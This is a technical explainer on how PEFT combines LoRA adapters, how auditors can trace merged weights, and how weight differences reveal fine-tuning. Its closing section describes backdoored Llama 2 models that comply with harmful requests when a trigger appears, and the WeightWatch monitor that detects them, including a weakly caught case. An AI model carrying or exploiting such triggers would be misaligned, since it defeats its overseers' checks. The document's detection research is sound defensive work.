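The sign must go on only one of B and A. If it goes on both, the minus signs cancel and the method adds the adapter instead of subtracting it. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, which documents a different library, describes putting the sign on B alone. In the example, coefficients of 1 and −1 then make B (1, −1) and A (1, 1), so the product has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The bottom-right entry is correctly −1, but the cross terms remain. `cat` avoids both problems. It multiplies A by the coefficient directly, without taking a square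 root.

### Adding the products and cutting the rank

`svd` computes the full update of each adapter, adds them with their coefficients, and takes the SVD of the sum. It keeps the k largest parts:

c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Here each σ is a singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. The new B holds the output directions multiplied by their singular values, and the new A holds the input directions. No other matrix of rank k is closer to the true sum in Frobenius norm. This method introduces no cross terms, but it discards everything after the first k parts.

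By default, k is the largest rank among the adapters, which is 1 in the example. The sum is the identity matrix, which has rank 2, so `svd` keeps only one of the two directions. Both singular values are 1, so the choice is arbitrary. If it keeps adapter 1, the input (3, 5) gives (3, 0). If adapter 2 had a coefficient of 0.5, `svd` would keep adapter 1 and erase adapter 2.

Real adapters usually lose less than this, because most of an update's size tends to be in a few directions. But truncation drops the smallest directions, and size is a poor guide to importance. For example, truncating the sum of the mathematics and language adapters that Aharon and colleagues audited could lose much of the language adapter, because its update was far smaller. Setting `svd_rank` to the sum of the ranks avoids this loss, but makes the new adapter as large as the one from `cat`.

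The *LoRA* guide adds that `svd` doesn't support adapters in 16-bit formats. Since `svd` is the default, someone who loads a model in BF16 and doesn't choose a combination type may run into this limit.

The 2024 code also appears to apply the scaling factor s twice in this method. It multiplies each coefficient by s and applies the result to the output of `get_delta_weight`, which already seems to be sBA. An adapter with rank 16 and alpha 32 has s = 2, so it would be merged at twice the intended strength. The error would have no effect when s = 1.

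### Pruning before combining

The remaining types prune each adapter before adding, to try to reduce conflicts between them. The `density` setting is the fraction of entries to keep. Methods without `_svd` in their name prune A and B separately and use the square roots of c, which produces cross terms just as `linear` does. The `_svd` versions prune the full updates, combine them, and then reduce the rank.

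Pruning individual entries breaks an update's low-rank structure, so a rank-16 matrix with half its entries set to zero usually has a much higher rank. The `_svd` versions therefore lose part of the merged update when they truncate it to `svd_rank`, even if `svd_rank` is the sum of the adapters' ranks.

#### Magnitude pruning

`magnitude_prune` keeps the largest entries of each matrix, sets the rest to zero, and then takes the weighted sum. At a density of 0.5, it leaves the matrices in the example unchanged, because at least half of the entries in each are already zero. `magnitude_prune` therefore gives four ones, like `linear`, and `magnitude_prune_svd` keeps one direction, like `svd`.

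#### TIES

TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) tries to stop adapters from cancelling each other out. Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide describes three steps, which PEFT applies at each position in the matrix:

1. Trim each adapter by keeping only its largest entries.
2. Choose a sign, positive or negative, from the values that remain.
3. Average the values that have the chosen sign and ignore the others.

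PEFT has two rules for choosing the sign. The default, `total`, takes the sign of the sum of the values, while `frequency` takes the more common sign. Suppose three adapters have 0.6, −0.2 and −0.3 at one position, all with c = 1. Plain addition would give 0.1. Because that sum is positive, `total` chooses positive and returns 0.6. Two of the three values are negative, so `frequency` chooses negative and returns −0.25.

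PEFT chooses the sign before it applies the coefficients, so an adapter affects that choice equally whether its coefficient is 0.1 or 2. An adapter with a negative coefficient affects the choice as if the coefficient were positive.

In the two-adapter example, `ties` produces a matrix of four ones. At each position in B and in A, only one adapter has a nonzero value, so there are no sign conflicts to resolve. `ties_svd` first produces the identity matrix, then loses one direction in the SVD truncation.

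Plain `ties` also compares the signs of A and B separately, even though flipping the signs of both leaves the update unchanged. An adapter with B = (−1, 0) and A = (−1, 0) has exactly the same update as adapter 1, but `ties` treats the two as completely in conflict. `ties_svd` avoids this by comparing the signs of the updates themselves.

#### DARE

DARE (drop and rescale) keeps each entry with probability p, the density, and sets the rest to 0. It then divides the kept entries by p. At a density of 0.5, an entry of 0.3 becomes either 0.6 or 0, so its average is still 0.3. `dare_linear` then takes a weighted sum, while `dare_ties` applies the sign choice and averaging from TIES.

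Individual results vary widely around the average. In the example with `dare_linear_svd` at a density of 0.5, each diagonal entry of the sum is either 2 or 0 before the SVD truncation. Both updates survive a quarter of the time, and neither survives another quarter of the time. `dare_linear` varies more because it prunes A and B independently. Each entry of the combined matrix is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the whole matrix is zero in 7 cases out of 16.

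Large matrices average out some of this noise, but not all of it. For a full update X, the expected squared norm of the random error is

((1 − p) / p) ‖X‖²

The typical error is half as large as the update at a density of 0.8, equally large at 0.5, and twice as large at 0.2. The error is spread thinly over many directions, so it may affect the outputs less than its size would lead one to expect. Before the rank cut, `dare_linear_svd` computes the plain weighted sum on average, so there is no reason to expect DARE alone to reduce conflicts between adapters. In Aharon and colleagues' test, DARE scored about the same as the naive merge.

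The functions in Hugging Face's *Model merge* reference don't accept a random seed. Two runs with the same adapters and coefficients can therefore produce different models unless the user sets PyTorch's seed first.

### Checking the installed version

PEFT's code changes between releases, and the doubts about signs and scaling come from an old version. The script below runs the two-adapter example through whichever version is installed:

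```python
from collections import OrderedDict
import torch
from torch import nn
from peft import LoraConfig, get_peft_model

def combine(kind, weights=(1.0, 1.0), alpha=1, **options):
    toy = nn.Sequential(OrderedDict(lin=nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False)))
    config = LoraConfig(r=1, lora_alpha=alpha, target_modules=["lin"])
    model = get_peft_model(toy, config, adapter_name="one")
    model.add_adapter("two", config)
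    layer = model.base_model.model.lin
    with torch.no_grad():
        for name, row in (("one", [1.0, 0.0]), ("two", [0.0, 1.0])):
            layer.lora_A[name].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([row]))
            layer.lora_B[name].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([row]).T)
        model.add_weighted_adapter(["one", "two"], list(weights), "both",
                                   combination_type=kind, **options)
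        return layer.get_delta_weight("both")

print(combine("cat"))                          # identity matrix
print(combine("linear"))                       # four ones
print(combine("linear", weights=(1.0, -1.0)))  # bottom right should be -1
print(combine("cat", alpha=2))                 # 2 on the diagonal
print(combine("svd", alpha=2, svd_rank=2))     # should match the line above
```

If the third result has +1 at the bottom right, the installed version puts the minus sign on both matrices. If the last result has 4 on the diagonal, that version counts the scaling twice. Adding `use_rslora=True` to the configuration tests whether the new adapter inherits the rsLoRA scaling. The `cat` result should still be the identity matrix, and a diagonal of 1.41 means the adapter has inherited it.

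### Which method to use

When PEFT added most of these methods in 2024, Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* recommended starting with `cat`, then trying `linear`, `magnitude_prune` and `dare_linear`, in that order. It suggested a density of 0.7 to 0.8 for the last two and 0.5 for `ties`. For `ties`, it also reported that the `frequency` majority sign method often worked better than the default. The post said `dare_ties` "wasn't giving good results".

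This advice is based on sample outputs, not benchmark scores. In one example, the developers combined an adapter for Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, with one for mental-health advice, and asked in Hinglish how to get rid of sad feelings. The Hinglish adapter alone gave a short but vague answer, and the mental-health adapter alone gave concrete advice in the wrong language. The combination gave concrete advice in Hinglish. The example shows that combining adapters can work, but it doesn't measure how often.

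`cat` is still a good first choice, and the arithmetic supports it better than the samples did. *LoRA Merging with SVD* weakens the case for trying `linear` next. If `cat` makes the adapter too large, `svd` with a generous rank makes more sense than `linear`.

PEFT's documentation isn't consistent on these points. The *Model merging* guide for version 0.19.0 still demonstrates `dare_ties`, at a density of 0.2. It also says that coefficients above 1 typically give better results because they preserve the correct scale. That may be true of TIES, which averages the surviving values and so tends to shrink them, but it is risky advice for `cat`, which adds the updates without averaging. Aharon and colleagues' adapters did far better at coefficients of 0.5 than at full strength.

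Adapters can be summed exactly and still produce a model that performs poorly. In *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to estimate depth and to label the objects in pictures, using one shared adapter for all the tasks. In one run, its depth score on the NYUv2 benchmark rose from 0.278 to 0.497 while its labelling score on the Cityscapes benchmark fell from 0.386 to 0.298. The researchers then made six exact merges of their saved checkpoints, hoping to do well on both tasks. The merged models mostly gained on one task what they lost on the other. Only the Cityscapes kind of labelling did better than a simple blend of the checkpoints would predict. The merges involved no cross terms or truncation, so the tasks themselves seem to have competed for the same weights.

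### Predicting which adapters will merge well

Testing every combination of adapters in a large collection takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which adapters conflict. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor called MergeProbe. After the first 10% of an adapter's training, it predicts retention, the share of the adapter's gain that survives the merge, as in a parity test.

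MergeProbe works from about 200 numbers per adapter, which come from the partly trained weights and one batch of 256 examples. They describe, among other things:

- whether two updates point in the same direction
- whether their As and Bs use the same input and output directions
- whether the two tasks' gradients would push the weights in opposite directions
- how much one adapter disturbs the model's internal activity on the other's task

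MergeProbe uses 300 decision trees to turn these numbers into a prediction for each pair of adapters. A second model covers larger groups, because three adapters can conflict even when every pair looks safe. MergeProbe then recommends merging the adapters, changing their coefficients, pruning conflicting layers, or keeping them separate.

The paper gives retention figures for five adapters, covering mathematics, code, science, instruction following and safety:

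| Method | Average retention | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging | 70.5% | 58.3% |
| TIES | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| FlyLoRA, which trains adapters to overlap less | 86.7% | 81.9% |
| MergeProbe | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| Separate adapters, always choosing the right one | 99.1% | 98.7% |

These figures are weak evidence because they come from a simulator and pilot runs, and Tang and colleagues present them as an illustration of the ordering they expect. The comparison also favours MergeProbe, which can keep difficult adapters separate while methods such as TIES have to merge all five. When MergeProbe had to merge every adapter directly, its average retention fell to 80.3%, below FlyLoRA's. Most of its advantage over FlyLoRA and TIES therefore seems to come from leaving difficult adapters unmerged.

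The simplest of the signals is still worth computing, because it needs only the adapter files. It is the cosine similarity between two updates, and you can find the top of the fraction without building either full matrix:

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace((B₂ᵀB₁)(A₁A₂ᵀ))

Dividing the inner product of the two updates by the product of their Frobenius norms gives their cosine. Tang and colleagues take a cosine above 0.7 to mean that the sum is likely to be too large in a shared direction, and one below −0.2 to mean that the updates partly cancel. The two adapters in the running example have a cosine of 0, so their sum keeps both updates intact. However, `linear` still fills half of the combined matrix with cross terms, so a reassuring cosine applies only to methods that add the products.

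A low cosine doesn't rule out interference either, since one adapter can change the activations another depends on even when their weights barely overlap. The problem may also be confined to a few layers. Tang and colleagues attribute most of the lost retention to a few upper layers. In *Evolutionary Negative Module Pruning for Better LoRA Merging*, Cao, Gou and colleagues likewise find that certain LoRA layers make the merged model worse, and they propose finding and removing those layers before merging.

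## Why merged weights do not show which adapter did what

Even when a merge adds several adapters' updates exactly, it saves only their total. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a way to combine many adapters into one, warns that merging makes a model's behaviour harder to trace to particular training data or adapter providers. This complicates copyright claims and safety audits.

An auditor can't recover the base weights from a merged matrix alone. With the base weights, the auditor can calculate the total update, but not the separate updates that it combines. Even having every adapter isn't enough to determine which one is responsible for a given behaviour. Each of these limits has exceptions, some of them common in practice.

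### Separating the base from the update

The merged matrix in the running example has the rows (6, 3) and (9, 6). An auditor who has only this matrix and knows that the update has rank 1 can't identify the base, because subtracting any rank-1 matrix leaves a possible base. For example, subtracting a matrix of threes leaves the rows (3, 0) and (6, 3), and the auditor has no mathematical reason to prefer the true base over this one. Searching for intruder dimensions doesn't help, because that also requires the base.

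Several merged models made from the same base are much more revealing. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered base weights from a handful of merged models, without the adapters. Their method works on each matrix separately:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix and keep only the r largest parts of the SVD. This estimates each model's update.
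3. Subtract each estimated update from its merged matrix, and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The method works because the models share one base and differ only by low-rank updates. Five merged models were enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with adapters from a public website. Mistral 7B needed eight with adapters trained on preferences between answers, and twelve with adapters trained to follow instructions. The recovered Mistral weights were typically within about 10⁻⁸ of the originals. BF16 rounding errors are far larger, so the merged weights must have been more precise than BF16, and recovery from BF16 merges would probably be less accurate.

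Horwitz and colleagues present this as a security problem, because a company that keeps its base model private but publishes several merged versions may be letting others recover the base model's weights.

### Separating one update from another

Now suppose that an auditor has the base, subtracts it, and finds that the difference is the identity matrix. Two rank-1 adapters could have produced it by acting along the axes:

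- adapter 1, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0)
- adapter 2, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1)

Two other adapters could have produced it by acting along the diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2:

- adapter 3, with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5)
- adapter 4, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

All four updates have rank 1 and norm 1, and the cosine within each pair is 0, so an auditor who knew these values in advance still couldn't tell which pair was merged. But the pairs split the output differently. For the input (3, 5), adapters 1 and 2 contribute (3, 0) and (0, 5), while adapters 3 and 4 contribute (4, 4) and (−1, 1). If the 5 in the output is the problem, adapter 2 is wholly responsible in the first pair, while adapters 3 and 4 share responsibility in the second.

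The same thing happens at any size. Place all the adapters side by side in one large B and A, as `cat` does. Then for any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

R mixes the columns of B, and R⁻¹ makes the compensating change to the rows of A, so the total update stays the same. Each adapter's update also stays the same if R only mixes columns within the same adapter, but the separate updates generally change if R mixes columns from different adapters. In the example, B and A are both the identity matrix, and the R whose columns are the two diagonal directions turns adapters 1 and 2 into adapters 3 and 4.

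The parts can be much larger than the total. If R has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), the identity splits into one update with rows (1, −10) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 10) and (0, 1). Each update has a norm of about 10, while the total has a norm of 1.4. A small weight difference therefore doesn't rule out two large adapters that mostly cancel each other.

This ambiguity also exists inside a single adapter. A rank-16 adapter has 16 columns in B, each paired with a row in A. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) points out that these numbered components "carry no intrinsic identity", because a different R gives different components but the same update. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, deleting one numbered component can change the update by any amount from the update's smallest singular value upwards, depending only on the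 choice of R. *GPart* (2026) concludes that a quantity that varies with R describes the particular matrices saved in the file rather than the update they produce.

#### What the SVD finds

Splitting the total update with an SVD does not necessarily recover the adapters. The SVD's directions must be at right angles to each other, and training does not require this of adapters.

Suppose one adapter's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and another's has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). The first has size 1 along the direction (1, 0), and the second has size 2 along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. Their sum has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its SVD has parts of size 2.62 and 0.38 along the directions (1, 0.62) and (1, −1.62), and none of these sizes or directions match those of either adapter.

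The SVD returns the adapters' own parts if one adapter's input and output directions are all orthogonal to the other's and no two singular values are equal. Even then, it doesn't show which adapter each part came from. Two rank-16 adapters would give 32 parts, which can be split into two groups of 16 in about 300 million ways. An auditor would have to repeat the sorting for every matrix.

#### What rank can still show

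The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. If the difference between the merged and base weights has rank 48 and the merge added ordinary LoRA updates, the adapters' ranks must add up to at least 48. In practice, rounding adds many tiny singular values, so the auditor counts only those clearly above the rounding error. DoRA, PiSSA and pruning can also raise the rank.

A merged update of rank 48 could come from one adapter of rank 48 or three of rank 16, so its rank doesn't determine the number of adapters. It could also come from one person training in three rounds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that training and merging a new rank-r adapter K times can reach any update of rank up to Kr. The adapters' ranks can also add up to more than 48, because adapters can share directions. For example, adding a rank-1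 update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) gives a matrix of rank 1.

Rank is more informative when an auditor has several models that each contain one adapter. Subtracting one merged model from another removes the shared base weights and normally leaves a matrix whose rank is the sum of the two adapters' ranks. If three models give pairwise ranks of 24, 40 and 48, the adapters must have ranks 8, 16 and 32. Horwitz and colleagues found the right ranks this way in all of the hundreds of combinations they tried. The same subtraction revealed that one model in a group built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was actually built on 1.4, because its differences from the others had full rank.

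### Why known adapters don't settle behaviour

Suppose the auditor has every adapter and knows exactly what each one added to each matrix. The additions to a single matrix combine simply, but the model's output depends on many layers in sequence.

Suppose a model has two layers that each multiply their input by 1. Adapter 1 adds 1 to the first layer's weight, and adapter 2 adds 1 to the second layer's. Either adapter alone turns an input x into 2x, so adding their separate effects would give 3x. Together they give 4x, because adapter 2 works on an input that adapter 1 has already changed. This happens even when the merge adds the updates exactly, so it is separate from the cross terms that `linear` produces.

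Nonlinear functions between the layers can make the interaction stronger. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. If the base model produces −3 at some point, the function turns it into 0. If each adapter adds 2, either one alone raises the value to −1, which also becomes 0. Both together raise it to 1, which passes through to the next layer. Removing either adapter removes the whole effect, so there is no natural way to say how much of it each one caused.

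Adapters that are harmless alone can be harmful together. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combining benign components can create unexpected vulnerabilities.

Interactions can also destroy an ability. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, one trained to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and the other to refuse harmful ones. The two were merged with four standard methods, and every merged model kept the refusals but lost most of the ability to classify. The paper attributes the loss to a difference in size, since the refusal training changed each layer four to five times as much as the classification training. It rules out the explanation that the two updates pointed in opposite directions. Knowing both updates helped explain the loss, but only after testing had revealed it.

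How long each adapter was trained also matters. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that training individual LoRA adapters for too long made the merged model worse, and more so than with full fine-tuning. The effect was weaker for higher-rank adapters.

### A merge that brought back hidden reasoning

Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports a case where a merge seems to revive a behaviour that one of the adapters had suppressed. The base model was Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. Zou trained two rank-16 adapters for it with data from a medical project. The pretraining adapter learned from medical text, and the instruction adapter learned to follow instructions. Zou then merged them in different proportions:

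W + αΔW(pretraining) + (1 − α)ΔW(instruction)

The coefficient α went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Some prompts told the model not to show its reasoning. Zou measured leakage as the percentage of responses that contained a sign of written-out reasoning, such as a reasoning tag or the phrases "Step 1:" or "let's think". Signs inside quotations or code did not count.

As the share of the pretraining adapter rose, the merged models output their reasoning more often, even when prompted not to. They also followed instructions less well, but their medical knowledge held steady or improved. The pretraining updates were larger than the instruction updates throughout the model. The cosine similarity between the two was generally small, though it rose in the later layers. Zou concludes that the pretraining adapter restored a behaviour that the instruction adapter had suppressed.

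A simpler explanation is that raising α also weakens the instruction adapter, which has only a fifth of its strength at α = 0.8. This alone could increase leakage, without any interaction between the adapters. Running the instruction adapter by itself at the same reduced strengths would be a useful control.

The paper's headline figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase in leakage, doesn't resolve this because it compares two models that each use a single adapter. One uses the instruction adapter alone, and the other sets α = 1, which gives the instruction adapter a coefficient of zero.

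Zou also tested eight models from several families without fine-tuning them, so those results are not evidence about merging, but they show how much the measure depends on the prompt. Qwen3-8B showed signs of reasoning in 1% to 2% of responses to a mild instruction not to reason, and in 64% to 72% of responses to a strict one that named the reasoning tag. Zou acknowledges that the medical data may contain written-out reasoning, which an adapter could have learned to copy. The study is a good reason to test merged models for behaviours that an earlier adapter was meant to suppress, but it is weak evidence that the adapters interacted.

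### Measuring and reducing interference

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, give a more precise account of how one adapter disturbs another's task. Let h₁ be the input that a layer receives during task 1. After a merge, the layer computes

(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The first term on the right is the layer's output with adapter 1 alone, and B₂A₂h₁ is the interference. The size of the interference depends on the input as well as the weights. In the identity example, adapter 2 adds nothing to the input (3, 0) and adds 5 to the second number of (3, 5). An auditor who has both adapters but no examples of the task can't tell which case applies.

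Zhang and Zhou's method, OSRM, reduces the interference before training begins. It runs the base model on 100 examples from each of the other tasks and records the inputs to each layer. It then finds the r directions in which those inputs vary least and uses them as the starting rows of A₂, so that A₂ responds only weakly to the other tasks' inputs. Keeping A₂ fixed during training hurt performance on the adapter's own task, so Zhang and Zhou trained it too, and it changed by at most about 14%.

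Adapters were trained for eight language-understanding tasks, and all eight were merged. The table shows average scores after the merge. Fisher merging averages the parameters, giving more weight to those that seem important to a task.

| Model and merge method | Ordinary LoRA | OSRM |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, Task Arithmetic | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, TIES | 61.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Fisher | 61.1 | 59.6 |
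| Llama 3 8B, Task Arithmetic | 63.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, TIES | 53.0 | 52.7 |

OSRM helped in most of the tested combinations, and the separate RoBERTa adapters were about as good as before (87.9 against 88.1). But more than half of the 9.5-point gain for Llama 3 8B came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 10.0 to 52.9. OSRM did about as well as ordinary LoRA with only a few tasks, and better with more than five. Much of the loss from merging remained even with OSRM, as the merged RoBERTa model scored 11 points below the separate adapters.

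### Orthogonal updates can share a behaviour

Two adapters with a cosine near zero, meaning they are nearly orthogonal, do not necessarily do separate jobs. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a strict form of orthogonality on an image generator. The method randomly assigns each number in a layer's output to at most one adapter, so the adapters' contributions can't overlap. The researchers trained adapters for 30 objects and animals, merged every pair, and asked people which images showed both subjects better.

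The fair comparison for the orthogonal version is a method that drops weights at the same rate but allows overlap. People preferred the orthogonal version to that method in 52.7% of cases, which is close to chance, so removing the overlap did almost nothing to keep the two subjects apart. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, mainly because dropping weights made the images worse.

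Nearly orthogonal updates can also teach a model the same thing. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. The average cosine between two updates was 0.0066, and no pair exceeded 0.013. When the researchers asked questions about an article with its text in the prompt, an adapter trained on a randomly chosen other article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. When they withheld the text and tested the article's facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences, the random adapter gave only 2% of the improvement, which was indistinguishable from zero.

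All the adapters had learned to find answers in a text, and each had also learned a little about its own article. In a merge of many adapters, an auditor might be able to trace a particular fact to one adapter, but could not do the same for the improvement in reading, because all of them had learned it. Merges of 16 or more adapters kept 87% to 89% of the reading improvement but only 12% to 16% of the improvement on facts, and even the latter may be noise.

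Pulici and colleagues also explain why the cosines are so uninformative. The matrix A starts from random numbers, so even two adapters whose training pushed them in identical directions would have an expected cosine of only about 0.0018. But the typical value varies a lot between set-ups. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), adapters for the same model and task, trained from different random starts, had an average cosine of 0.424.

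### What extra information restores

An auditor who has more than the merged model and its base can often tell much more about which adapter did what. If the auditor knows that one adapter changed only the attention matrices and the other changed only the feed-forward layers, they can separate the weight difference exactly, because each changed matrix belongs to one adapter. The adapters' effects on behaviour can still be hard to separate, as in the two-layer example, where the adapters changed different layers and together produced 4x.

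Comparing the weight difference with candidate adapters helps even when the updates overlap. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a difference of rank 32 uses only 32 of the 4096 available directions, so an unrelated rank-16 adapter would almost certainly not fit inside it by chance. All four adapters in the identity example fit equally well because that difference uses every direction in a 2 × 2 matrix, so any adapter would fit.

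*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) shows that when updates are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of the total update with a known adapter gives a good estimate of that adapter's contribution. Similar candidates are harder to separate. The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) estimates the proportions of known models in a merge. It warns that the split is "poorly identified" when the changes in two candidates have a correlation above 0.95.

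People who merge adapters can also save enough information to undo the merge. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) stores a set of shared directions and each adapter's coefficients along them, then uses these to rebuild an approximation of each adapter. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) instead adds learned corrections to the merged weights to cancel the influence of the other tasks. Both methods need information from the original adapters or fine-tuned models that an ordinary merged checkpoint doesn't contain.

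## Finding what the merge changed by comparing it with the base model

An auditor who has the merged checkpoint and its base model, but none of the adapters, can subtract the base weights from the merged weights to get the combined update. This shows which matrices the merge changed, by how much, and often in how many directions. Working out how those changes affect the model's behaviour takes other tools. Researchers have developed several since 2025, mostly for models fine-tuned only once.

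### Subtracting the base

The script below compares the two models matrix by matrix. It loads both in FP32 so the subtraction adds almost no rounding error.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

def weights(path):
    return AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(path, dtype=torch.float32).state_dict()

base, merged = weights("path/to/base"), weights("path/to/merged")
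print("In only one model:", base.keys() ^ merged.keys())

for name, W in base.items():
    V = merged.get(name)
    if V is None or V.shape != W.shape:
        print(name, "has no match of the same shape")
        continue
    diff = V - W
    if not diff.any():
        continue                              # identical in both models
    print(name, f"relative norm {(diff.norm() / W.norm()).item():.3%}")
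    if diff.ndim == 2 and min(diff.shape) > 1:
        s = torch.linalg.svdvals(diff).clamp_min(1e-12)
        drops = s[:-1][:256] / s[1:][:256]
        print("  sharpest drop after value", drops.argmax().item() + 1,
              f"by a factor of {drops.max().item():.1f}")
```

For a model with seven billion weights, the two copies need about 56 GB of memory. For larger models, it is easier to read one matrix at a time from the saved files. The auditor has to dequantise any quantised checkpoint before comparing it. For three-dimensional expert tensors, the script prints only the overall norm, so the auditor has to run an SVD on each slice separately.

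The list of changed matrices partly replaces the adapter's lost configuration. If only the query and value matrices differ, the adapter probably targeted those. A matrix missing from the list may still have been a target, because rounding can erase a small update completely. If every tensor differs, including the normalisation layers that LoRA usually leaves alone, the auditor may be using the wrong base model.

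Plotting the relative norms by layer, with a separate line for each kind of matrix, shows where the change is concentrated. There is no single normal value: the earlier examples were 11% for a GPT-3 matrix and 0.009% for the Nemotron adapter. But a value near 141% is a warning sign, because that is the expected result of subtracting two unrelated matrices of equal norm. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out that someone could cause this deliberately by shuffling the order of a model's hidden dimensions, so that subtraction compares the wrong numbers, but that the size of the difference would reveal the shuffling.

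### What the singular values look like

The singular values of the difference are the best clue to what kind of training produced it. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the usual patterns are:

| Source of the difference | Singular values |
|---|---|
| One rank-16 LoRA adapter, saved in FP32 | up to 16 clear values, then almost zero |
| One rank-16 LoRA adapter, saved in BF16 | up to 16 clear values, then a long, low tail |
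| Three rank-16 LoRA adapters, saved in BF16 | up to 48 clear values, then the same kind of tail |
| DoRA | a gradual decline that can hide the low-rank part |
| Full fine-tuning | a gradual decline without a sharp drop |

Rounding usually doesn't hide the update's low-rank pattern. Suppose a 4096 × 4096 base matrix has a Frobenius norm of 64, and a rank-16 update has a norm of 0.64 spread evenly over its directions. Each of the update's 16 nonzero singular values is then 0.16. BF16 rounding adds an error with a norm of about 0.1, but this error is spread over all 4096 directions. The largest singular value of a random n × n matrix is about 2/√n of its Frobenius norm, or 1/32 here, so the rounding error's largest singular value is about 0.003. The update's singular values are about 50 times larger.

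The low-rank pattern can remain detectable even when rounding erases most of the individual changes. In Sandha and colleagues' BF16 merge, the saved change had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the trained update. If a rank-16 update to a matrix of this size had the same cosine similarity with its saved change, its typical singular value would be 0.26/√16, or 6.5% of the saved change's norm. The strongest direction of random noise would be at about 3%. At a cosine similarity of 0.11, as for some of their FP8 matrices, the update's typical singular value would be about 2.8%, which is hard to distinguish from the noise. These estimates are rough because they treat the rounding errors as random.

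For DoRA, the auditor can fit each merged row as a multiple of the matching base row, then subtract that multiple instead of the base row. If the singular values of the difference then drop sharply, DoRA is a plausible explanation. The fit is approximate because the adapter's update affects it slightly.

Full fine-tuning spreads its changes across many more directions than LoRA does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) measured this on three fully fine-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma 3 270M model. In the median layer, the 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared norm of the change to a feed-forward matrix. For a rank-16 LoRA update, they would hold all of it, apart from rounding.

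### Monitoring the directions that changed most

The strongest output directions of the difference are those in which fine-tuning can change a layer's output most. Zhong and Raghunathan use them to detect unusual inputs while the model is running. Their method, WeightWatch, has three steps:

1. In each layer, take the SVD of the difference for two matrices, the output matrix of the attention mechanism and that of the feed-forward part. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
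2. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token.
3. Flag any later input that takes a cosine outside its recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

Some harmless inputs will also fall outside a range. If n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for a direction, the next one has a 1/n chance of being the lowest and a 1/n chance of being the highest. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with about 1,160 monitored directions and 45,000 conversations, this limit is about 5%, and the measured rate was below 1%.

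The backdoors in the main test made Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests when a trigger was in the prompt. The table shows how many of the triggered responses WeightWatch flagged:

| How the backdoor was trained | Versions tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 100% |
| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 1 | 66.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 45 | 93.3% to 100% |
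| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 5 | 99.8% |

BEAT, a rival method that only queries the model, detected between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts on the five reinforcement-learning models, at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out the weakest LoRA model. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that WeightWatch did badly on this model because two of the model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. That doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the share of flagged responses rose only to 69.7% when they trained a similar model with rare trigger words. They don't say whether they merged the LoRA adapters before subtracting. Merging first makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but they didn't test the effect of rounding.

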